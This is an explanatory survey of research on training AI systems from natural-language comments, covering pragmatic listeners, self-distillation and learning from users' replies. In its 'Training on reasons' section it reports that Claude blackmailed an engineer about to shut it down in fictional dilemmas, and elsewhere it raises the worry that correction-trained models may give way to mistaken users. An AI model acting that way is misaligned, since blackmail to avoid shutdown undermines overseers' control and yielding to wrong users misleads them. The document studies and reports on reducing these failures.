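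To see how people teach when nobody restricts their language, the researchers paired up 208 online workers for a game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, but couldn't see their values. The other player could see the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers relied more on descriptions at first, then switched to praise as the learner improved. Instructions were probably rare because spelling out the best route takes more words than "pink squares are good", so the proportions could be very different for other tasks.

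The researchers then built three artificial learners:

- The literal learner uses only the sentiment and features it finds in the words.
- The pragmatic learner also considers what the teacher probably meant. It treats a neutral message such as "pink circles" as praise for pink circles, and it marks down every feature the teacher didn't mention.
- The neural network learned from the recorded games to predict a teacher's weights directly from a message and the behaviour before it.

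They tested these learners with 148 new people as teachers. Scores are percentages of the best possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human, from the original games | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner came close to human performance, even though only the human learners could see their score after each round. Its advantage was largest for descriptions. In a separate test using only descriptions, it scored 58%, compared with 41% for the literal learner. The neural network misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

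### "Too long, but everything in it is right"

Suppose the teacher says this about summary A. The system splits messages at punctuation, so it treats this as two comments. "Too long" is a complaint about length, the opposite of brevity, so it counts in favour of brevity. The other half is praise for accuracy. Say the two halves have sentiments of −2 and +2. With the researchers' settings (a variance of 25 for each weight at the start and 0.5 for the noise), the estimate for each weight becomes

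2 × 25 / (25 + 0.5) = 1.96

The assistant has learned that the teacher values both accuracy and brevity, but it weights them equally, when the real ratio is three to one. It would therefore value B at 2.9 and A at 2.0, and replace A with B, which the teacher likes less. The comment would be more useful to an assistant that can write a new summary, because a short and fully accurate one is best under either set of weights.

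The agent would learn less from a plain "good". If the teacher said it about A, the agent would raise only the weight on accuracy, because A isn't brief. If the teacher said it about B, the agent would raise the weight on brevity to 2.3 and on accuracy to 1.2, even if the teacher liked B only for the parts it got right.

If the teacher said only "too long", without adding "but everything in it is right", the pragmatic learner could wrongly give accuracy a lower value because the teacher didn't mention it. This inference made sense in the game, where teachers named the most valuable objects, but people reviewing a summary often mention only what is wrong.

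### When people instruct and when they describe

A teacher who wants summary A fixed before a meeting might say "cut the second paragraph". A teacher who will receive a summary every morning would do better to explain what they care about. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models this difference with a guide who advises a tourist picking mushrooms. The guide can see only the first patch the tourist will visit and can say only one thing. The number of patches the tourist will visit is the horizon, H.

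The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or describe the value of a feature ("green is worth 2"). A tourist who takes an instruction literally follows it when that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. The value of a sentence to the guide is the tourist's average reward per patch:

U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

The model treats the guide as noisily rational, with sentences as the options.

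In this game, a mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern (spotted 1, plain 0, striped −1). Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). An agent told to take the spotted red one earns 1 point here but an average of only 0.25 in later patches, which usually don't contain that mushroom. An agent told "Green is worth 2" has to pick at random in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, and earns −0.67 on average, but it earns an average of about 1.28 in each later patch.

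| Patches visited | Average reward from the instruction | Average reward from the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Sumers and colleagues tested the model on 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing sentences from menus. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four.

An agent can use this pattern to infer how far ahead a speaker was thinking. An instruction suggests the speaker was thinking about the present situation, while a description suggests they were thinking further ahead. The researchers' pragmatic listener estimates this horizon and the speaker's reward function together. Using the sentences people chose, it earned an average of 0.94 per later patch, out of a maximum of 1.75, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon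 of one or four patches did slightly worse than the one that inferred it.

The whole gain came from instructions, where pragmatic interpretation added 0.42 per patch. A pragmatic listener infers from "take the spotted red one" that spots are probably good, whereas a literal listener learns nothing about any other mushroom. Pragmatic interpretation lost 0.07 on descriptions. The model assumes that a guide will exaggerate if this helps the tourist choose well, so it treats the stated values as unreliable, but people nearly always told the truth. In the earlier game with the robot, pragmatic interpretation helped most with descriptions, probably because they were free text and often left the sentiment unstated. Pragmatic interpretation therefore helps when people leave things out, but it can make results worse when they say exactly what they mean.

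### Teaching by saying what the agent did

Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, removed judgement from the comments altogether. Their teacher never says whether the agent did well or what it should have done. Training works like this:

1. The agent receives a request, such as "go to the kitchen", and tries to carry it out.
2. The teacher describes what it did: "You went to the bedroom."
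3. The agent stores its route as a correct example of going to the bedroom.
4. It trains on all its stored examples, so that it will produce that route when somebody asks for the bedroom.

When an agent fails at one request, what it did would have fulfilled a different one. The descriptions teach the agent what the words mean, but add nothing about what the teacher wants, which is already clear from the request. The agent can combine what it learns. For example, an agent that has heard "turn right, walk to the bedroom" has some practice with the first half of "turn right, walk to the kitchen".

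Descriptions also teach the agent little if it starts out moving at random, because they resemble no real request. Nguyen and colleagues therefore mixed the agent's own attempts with plausible behaviour from another source, such as routes that avoid collisions and loops, and phased out this outside behaviour during training. Without it, the agent learned almost nothing.

They tested the method on navigating photographed buildings and on editing words from instructions such as "replace all n with c".

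| Feedback | Success at navigation | Success at word editing | Responses needed for 30% success at navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 93.0% | 45,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 89.0% | 406,000 |
| Rewards (best result) | 20.5% | 0% | Never reached it |

The agent learned nearly as much from descriptions as from demonstrations, and a teacher can give descriptions without knowing how to do the task. But training used 406,000 descriptions, more than any person would write. The teachers were simulated with models trained on requests that people had written, and all the agents started with no knowledge of language. A modern language model can already interpret words like "bedroom", so it should need far fewer descriptions, though this experiment can't show how many.

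Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a version of the method converges in one-step tasks if the teacher's descriptions are perfectly consistent and varied enough to distinguish behaviours. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) extends this theory with a formal measure of how much reward an agent loses while learning this way.

### When words teach faster than rewards

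Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much faster an agent can learn from language than from rewards. Their agent never sees its reward. It considers many hypotheses about the task or the user's tastes and discards those that conflict with the feedback.

The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard it is to learn from comments. An attempt counts towards it if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all earlier attempts but predict rewards for this one that differ by more than a set amount. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of such attempts. If it is small, the agent can learn what to do from a few comments.

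Suppose the agent has to find a chain of L correct reasoning steps, with S options for each step. The last column of the table uses S = 10 and L = 5.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows in line with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right (a reward) | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
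| The whole correct chain | A constant | 1 |

With only a right-or-wrong reward, the agent may have to try every combination. If feedback identifies the first mistake, the agent can solve one step at a time. Learning from language can be exponentially faster in this sense, since each extra step multiplies the difficulty of learning from the reward by ten but adds only one to the difficulty of learning from corrections.

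The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must be able to work out what reward each hypothesis implies and whether a comment contradicts it. The true hypothesis must also be among the candidates and, on average, fit the comments at least as well as any other. A teacher's occasional mistakes don't violate this last condition, but regularly blaming the wrong thing does.

Xu and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called HELiX. It prompts a language model for several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and the best action under each. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward under any hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX earned more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than prompting the model for a single line of reasoning and an action. The feedback in those games was much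 less ambiguous than a user's complaint about a summary.

### What language models have made easier

Language models have made it much easier to work out what a comment refers to. Sumers and colleagues had to write lists of synonyms so that their learner would match "magenta" and "purple" to the same colour. HELiX instead relies on a language model's knowledge of language. But some references remain ambiguous even to a fluent reader, such as the "that" in "Don't do that again".

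The best models are also good at implicature, which is meaning that a speaker suggests without stating. For example, "Is there a shorter version?" is probably a request for one. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on English and Chinese, including dialogue from television comedies. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the average of ten native speakers on five of the six tests with longer dialogue. On English irony, it scored 95% to their 85%. Most of the other models did worse than people, and their mistakes were more often literal readings. The multiple-choice format may have inflated all the models' scores, because a real user doesn't supply a list of possible meanings.

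Models can also read too much into a remark. In an example from Arai and Ren (2026), *DRInQ*, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 hard questions, the best of 12 models scored 67% and people averaged 88%. That gap overstates the general problem, because the researchers selected partly for questions on which models and people disagreed, and kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed. The models were also older than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

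Unstated exceptions are still a serious problem. Someone who says "keep summaries short" probably doesn't want a short summary of a contract they are about to sign. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's stored preference and request were the same, but the preference suited only one of the situations. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. They answered both situations appropriately in only 4% to 18%.

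In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee was at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing from four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. So the model could recognise the exception without acting on it. The scores are somewhat harsh, because Lu and colleagues left out answers that covered both possibilities, which a user might find helpful, and another language model did the grading. Even so, a stricter prompt didn't solve the problem.

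Storing more comments may make this worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that every model it tested overused personal information more with a memory system than without one. In an example of this kind of error from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user who refuses to see tribute bands asks for help choosing a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, and the assistant recommends the "original" branch to match the user's taste in concerts.

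Comments are harder still to learn from when the teacher blames the wrong cause, because understanding the words perfectly doesn't help. The teacher might call a summary too long when the problem is that the main point comes last. An assistant that takes the comment at face value will shorten the summary but leave the main point at the end. Nguyen and colleagues met a simple version of this problem in their word-editing task. If the agent turns "embolden" into "emboldec", the teacher could say that it replaced every n with c or that it replaced the last letter with c, but only one of these descriptions matches the rule the agent used. They reduced the problem by showing the teacher several edits at once. If the agent also turns "now" into "cow", the second description no longer fits.

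The agent can also check with the teacher. Horter, in *DPhil the Future*, describes an Oxford project in which a robot uses a language model to spot requests that probably don't match what the person wants. If someone asks it to put the dishes in the dishwasher and some clearly aren't dishwasher-safe, it could double-check first. Similarly, if the teacher calls a 60-word summary too long, the assistant could ask whether they want fewer words or just the main point first.

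## Training language models on comments

If a teacher tells a language model that its summary is too long, it will usually write a shorter one. In the next conversation its summaries are long again, because the comment was only in the prompt and didn't change the network. A developer can store the comment and paste it into later prompts, but models then tend to apply it where it doesn't fit. The developer can instead train the network so that its first answer is the one it would have written after the comment.

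To train on a comment, the developer first has to turn it into an answer to copy or a number to maximise.

### Revise, select and copy

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) turned comments into answers to copy. Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on a larger scale the following year:

1. A model writes a summary, and a person comments on its most important flaw.
2. A language model reads the document, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions.
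3. The same language model estimates how well each revision follows the comment, and the developers keep the best one.
4. The developers fine-tune a model to write that revision from the document alone.

The last step leaves out both the comment and the flawed summary, so the model has to learn to write the better version without them. If the teacher called summary A too long, the model would train on a shorter version of A as if the teacher had written it.

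Scheurer and colleagues used 5,000 comments on summaries of Reddit posts. They then asked people to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | How often people preferred its summary |
|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the revisions | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the revisions, plus a reward model that picks the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% (separate test) |

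More than half of the improvement from 22.5% to 31.3% also appeared when the training summaries involved no comments. The lead over human-written summaries is small enough to be due to chance. The large jump came from adding a reward model trained on comparisons, which required writing 64 summaries for every request.

The revisions often didn't do what the comment asked. The selected revisions fixed the most important flaw the teacher had pointed out only 57% of the time, compared with 31% when the model revised its summary without seeing the comment. The selection step didn't help much. The model's choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time. Length was a good guide for these very short summaries, but it would be a poor one when the teacher's complaint was that a summary was too long.

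The method also requires a model that can follow comments. When the researchers asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. Current models are far better at this, which is one reason researchers have returned to training models on comments.

### Why practice at revising doesn't improve first answers

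Reinforcement learning is another way to use a revision. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a model that answers a question, receives a comment and answers again. The obvious approach of rewarding both answers has a limitation, because the reward for the second answer mostly teaches the model to write good answers after a comment. A user who asks a new question hasn't commented yet and wants the first answer to be right.

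Their first solution is self-distillation, which trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. If x is the question and y₁ is the revised answer, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x), where A = R(y₁) − b

R(y₁) is the reward for the revision, for example 1 if correct and 0 if not. This is COACH's update with A in place of the teacher's praise or criticism. A positive A therefore makes the revision more likely as an answer to the question alone.

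The baseline b is the reward above which an answer counts as better than usual. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard method for learning from rewards alone, has the model write several answers to a question and uses their average reward as b. This works badly for revisions. If the comments are so helpful that all eight revisions in a group are correct, their average reward is 1, so A is 0 for each and the model learns nothing from them. When each revision has a 95% chance of being correct, this happens in 66% of groups.

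Song and colleagues therefore use the average reward of the *first* attempts as b. If two of the eight first attempts were correct, b is 0.25, so each correct revision gets a push of 0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. As the first attempts improve, b rises towards 1 and the push for a correct revision shrinks towards 0, as it should when the model no longer needs the comment.

There is a statistical complication. The model wrote the revision with the comment in view, but training treats it as an answer to the question alone. A strict correction would multiply each update by

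π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, first answer, comment)

This ratio is very unstable for long answers. If each word of a 100-word revision is 10% less likely without the comment, the ratio is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A few revisions with much larger ratios would then dominate training. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving out the correction and accepting some bias.

Copying only the correct revisions, much as in the earlier fine-tuning method, amounts to setting b to 0, so incorrect revisions have no effect. This worked less well in their tests.

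### Predicting the comment

Song and colleagues' second solution doesn't train on the revision as a first answer. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers, the model learns to predict the comment it will receive, by minimising

−log π(comment | question, answer)

Song and colleagues argue that learning to write criticism improves a model's answers because a struggling model gets very little information from rewards. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get one useful signal, whereas every failed attempt comes with a comment on what went wrong. To predict those comments, the network has to represent the differences between good and bad answers. They support this explanation with a proof, but it covers only the early stage of training in a simplified model.

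The table gives the accuracy of first answers, with no comment available. Knights and Knaves is a puzzle about working out who is lying, and MATH500 is a set of competition maths problems.

| Task | Before training | Reward for one answer | Reward for both answers | Self-distillation | Comment prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
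| Binary matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 (first training set) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (second training set) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

On most of these tasks, rewarding both answers made little difference to the first one. The binary matrix puzzle was a clear exception, so practice at revising can sometimes improve the first answer too. The two new methods more than doubled accuracy on Knights and Knaves but added only two to eight percentage points on MATH500. The training and test puzzles were very similar, while the training and test maths problems came from different collections. Training on comments may therefore help most when new requests closely resemble those used in training.

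To check whether the wording mattered, the researchers replaced each comment with a sentence saying only that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. To do as well as before, the model needed to know what was wrong with its answer as well as get a second chance at the question.

A language model with 235 billion parameters wrote all of these comments, and the model that learned from them had 8 billion, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed from a large model to a small one. Comments from people would be vaguer and sometimes wrong, and Song and colleagues expect that developers would have to filter them.

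### Scoring every word

Both self-distillation and revise-and-fine-tune need the model to write a new answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have it reread the old one. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), works like this:

1. The model answers question x and receives feedback f.
2. The same model goes through its original answer again with the feedback in its prompt, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word.
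3. Each word gets a score, the logarithm of its probability with the feedback divided by its probability without it.
4. Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely, with no feedback in the prompt.

In symbols, the score for the word in position t is

Aₜ = log(π(yₜ | x, f, earlier words) / π(yₜ | x, earlier words))

Suppose the teacher calls summary A too long. At the end of its second paragraph, the assistant had gone on to write "Additionally". With made-up probabilities, the scores at that point might be:

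| Possible next word | Probability without the comment | Probability with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Additionally" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 |
| "However" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| End of the summary | 0.10 | 0.60 | +1.79 |

The assistant learns that it should have stopped there, although nobody showed it a shorter summary. Most earlier words would score close to zero because the comment gives no reason to change them. By contrast, GRPO gives every word in an answer the same score, so a bad ending lowers the score of a good opening.

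In a real example from Hübotter and colleagues, a model had to write a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n. After the comment "Don't include n", the scores picked out the part of the program that set the end of the range.

The main test of SDPO used 131 programming contest problems, with error messages and failed tests as the feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO still beat GRPO when its scores were averaged over each answer, but by a smaller margin, so the content of the feedback and the word-by-word scoring both helped.

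The researchers also compared SDPO with fine-tuning on successful revisions. Fine-tuning reached 42.7%, and it did more damage to the model's other abilities than SDPO did. The model's average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 41.4 after fine-tuning and to 42.4 after SDPO. One likely reason is that fine-tuning copies whole new answers, while SDPO adjusts answers the model already tends to give.

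The most important result for anyone hoping to train on users' comments may be a comparison of different kinds of feedback. The trained model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with only a correct solution taken from its other attempts at the same problem, and 48.3% with both. The difference matters for comments because a user who complains about a summary rarely has a correct one to attach.

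SDPO also depends on the model understanding the feedback. It helped larger models much more than small ones, and it did worse than GRPO on one model with 1.5 billion parameters. If a model misreads a comment, the scores will reinforce the misreading. Training can also become unstable because the network that supplies the scores is the one being trained. When the researchers let the scoring copy change freely, training eventually broke down and the best accuracy was 36%. Freezing that copy or updating it slowly gave 49% to 51%.

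### Feedback that leaves the good parts alone

Even a correct solution can be a poor fit as feedback for word-by-word scoring. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems and changed only what the scoring copy saw, which was either a reference solution or a critique that followed the model's own attempt step by step. They also trained a model with GRPO, using only right-or-wrong rewards.

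| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

The scores on individual words suggest why the critique did better than a reference solution. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the model's attempt and uses different notation. After reading it, the model gave negative scores to almost every word of its attempt, even when the attempt was completely correct, so training penalized the model's style as well as its mistakes.

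The critique avoided this by copying the correct steps word for word, replacing the first wrong step and continuing from there. The details turned out to matter a lot:

- When the critique said that a step was correct without copying it, the scores on that step drifted negative.
- When it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the scores on the mistake became positive.

Kara and Ersoy suspect that both effects occur because language models tend to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in the prompt. Hübotter and colleagues saw something similar. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5% when they put the model's whole original attempt into the prompt.

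The study had only 30 test problems, so the 13-point gap in the last column amounts to four problems. The researchers reported the best checkpoint for each measure separately, and the critic was a much larger model with access to the reference solution. But if the result holds up, developers shouldn't feed a remark like "the second paragraph is wrong" straight into self-distillation. It may be better to have another model turn the remark into a corrected copy of the summary that leaves the first paragraph unchanged. Other researchers have applied self-distillation to the replies in real user conversations, where the feedback is even messier.

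### Learning to take a correction during a conversation

All of these methods assume that the model makes good use of comments, which isn't always true. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who responds to a long explanation with "be concise". One commercial model shortened the explanation, while another replied that it would be concise from now on but left the explanation unchanged.

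This Google DeepMind group used the same kind of training as Cook and colleagues, with a student model and a tutor that has the answer. The tutor can be the same model as the student, since the answer is the only extra thing it needs. The tutor revealed the answer in only about 0.3% of cases.

Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeated a wrong answer word for word after a precise correction. After training on maths conversations, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard maths problems. It also made better use of a tutor's comments in other subjects:

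| Task with a tutor | Original model | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Ordinary training on single answers brought almost no improvement here. Training on conversations helped in all three subjects, although two thirds of the total gain came from the language puzzles. In ten other multi-step tasks with no tutor, such as Wordle and solving a maze, the average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7. Scores fell on two of the ten, including one on editing code.

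The researchers also trained the student to predict the tutor's comments, much as Song and colleagues did. The student could then criticise and revise its own work, and it did better this way than with the tutor's comments. Song and colleagues saw a similar benefit from self-criticism, but the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

Klissarov and colleagues worry that a model trained to accept correction might also give way when the user is wrong. Their training could easily encourage this, because the tutor always had the right answer and the student never had a reason to resist. A safer version might include some mistaken comments and reward the student for keeping a correct answer. The researchers also leave open how to turn what a model learns in one conversation into lasting knowledge, so this training complements self-distillation but can't replace it.

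### Training on reasons

When a comment is about one answer, the model has to infer which other cases the comment applies to. Developers can instead train the model on the reasons for the behaviour they want, hoping that those reasons will also apply to cases nobody has commented on.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

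| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the second row shows Claude refusing to do the wrong thing in a situation much like the test, yet training on these examples barely helped. To get the explanations in the third row, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed them before training. These instructions may have changed more about the answers than the amount of explanation, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of giving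 reasons. But the gap between 15% and 3% is large, and the researchers got similar results when they made all the sets the same size.

The advice examples are the most interesting because they look so unlike the test, with Claude only discussing a dilemma that the user faces. Claude wrote a first answer, then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. This is revise-and-fine-tune with a written principle in place of a teacher's comment. Most of the improvement came from the revision, since misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left that step out.

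Success on the test was also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate, broader set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Developers therefore have reason to keep some tests very different from the training examples. Otherwise, a model can stop failing the test while the underlying problem remains undetected.

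Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another experiment, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why training on documents works so well, and they tested mainly small and medium-sized models.

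These methods haven't solved the problem of generalisation. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training examples carry over much further than others, which is compatible with most examples having only limited reach.

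The evidence is more encouraging for specific, well-understood faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods for ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, and no such benchmark measures what one teacher wants from a summary.

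## Learning from users' replies and behaviour

Most users never give feedback in a form developers ask for. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click thumbs up or thumbs down. But users also rephrase their requests, complain, say thanks or leave, and conversation logs record these reactions. To learn from the logs, a developer has to find the feedback, work out what it refers to, decide whether it describes a fault, a personal taste or a new request, and then update the model.

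### Finding feedback nobody asked for

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' replies into five kinds. One author read 223 conversations from a public collection of real chats and found 101 cases of such feedback, spread over about a third of the conversations.

| Kind of reply | Possible reply to summary A | Cases found |
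|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Summarise this in a few sentences" | 37 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted only the findings" | 18 |
| Points out an error and nothing more | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Is that figure for this year?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

Complaints greatly outnumber thanks, probably because a complaint can get the user a better answer.

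A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so the researchers prompted a language model to do it. In the hand-marked conversations, it flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 real cases. Some of its errors were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model took this as a request for clarification, while the human reader took it as a new question. Newer models are probably better at this, but some replies are ambiguous to people too.

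The next step is to work out what the reply refers to. Most systems link it to the answer just before it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* points out that a user may instead want to change something from several turns earlier. Recognising a rephrased request also requires comparing it with the original.

### A fault, a taste or a new request

Feedback that reads like a correction may reflect only what one user wants. For example, a user who is given a pasta recipe may reply that it should be vegan, but the next person who asks for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* and use a language model to filter out such feedback. The model kept 48% of the real feedback as useful for everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions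 in a sample.

SLIFT, the method from *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that sorts the parts of a comment, makes a finer distinction by comparing each part with the original request. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy request x, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also satisfy part c of the reply. Each part then gets one of three labels:

- **Fix**, if V(x; c) = V(x). Every good answer already had to satisfy this part, so the model made a mistake.
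- **Spec**, if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. The user is choosing among good answers.
- **Null**, if the part is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else.

Suppose the teacher asked for a summary of under 200 words and replies to summary A, "That's 300 words. Put the risks first. And can you suggest a title for my talk?" The complaint about length is a Fix, the request to put the risks first is a Spec, and the request for a title is a Null. If the teacher had never mentioned a word limit, the complaint could also be a Spec.

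An 8-billion-parameter model sorted feedback from real conversations this way and labelled 19% of the parts Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By that count, about four fifths of the feedback gave no reason to change the model's default behaviour.

### Learning over several rounds of use

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested whether a model could improve from people's reactions alone. They used a game in which a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes. The person describes three to five of them, usually over several turns, and the model has to select exactly those. The method, RESPECT, works in rounds:

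1. The model plays about 330 games with people.
2. The original version of the same model rereads the games and labels the reaction to each move as positive or negative.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on every move so far that got a positive reaction.
4. The new model plays the next round.

Over six rounds, the share of games the model completed rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. To check whether the players had just learned to describe shapes in a way the model understood, the researchers brought back the original model in the last round. It completed 33%, which suggests nearly all the improvement came from training.

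The method works because a reaction such as "great" or "not again" is much easier to interpret than a description of an abstract shape. Even a model that is bad at the game can infer from the reaction how a move went. When the model labelled a reaction positive, human annotators judged it positive or neutral more than 90% of the time.

Training on positive reactions alone worked better than training on both positive and negative ones. There are so many possible moves that ruling one out does little to identify the right one. The game suits the method unusually well because the player knows the correct answer and can see what the model selected.

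### Learning from the user's next message

RESPECT uses only whether a reaction was positive. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) also uses the reaction's wording. It applies SDPO to ordinary chats, with the user's next message as the feedback.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given that complaint, the words after "YES" are less likely, so their log-ratio scores are negative. If the user had moved on to an unrelated question, the scores would have stayed close to zero. In the researchers' examples, the model therefore learned little from messages that weren't feedback, and nobody had to label them.

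The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations from a collection selected for signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 answers that a user had replied to. For comparison, the researchers also trained on the same number of conversations chosen at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
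|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the conversations are well chosen. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score for maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the chatbots' answers from the same conversations cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, partly because older models had written many of those answers.

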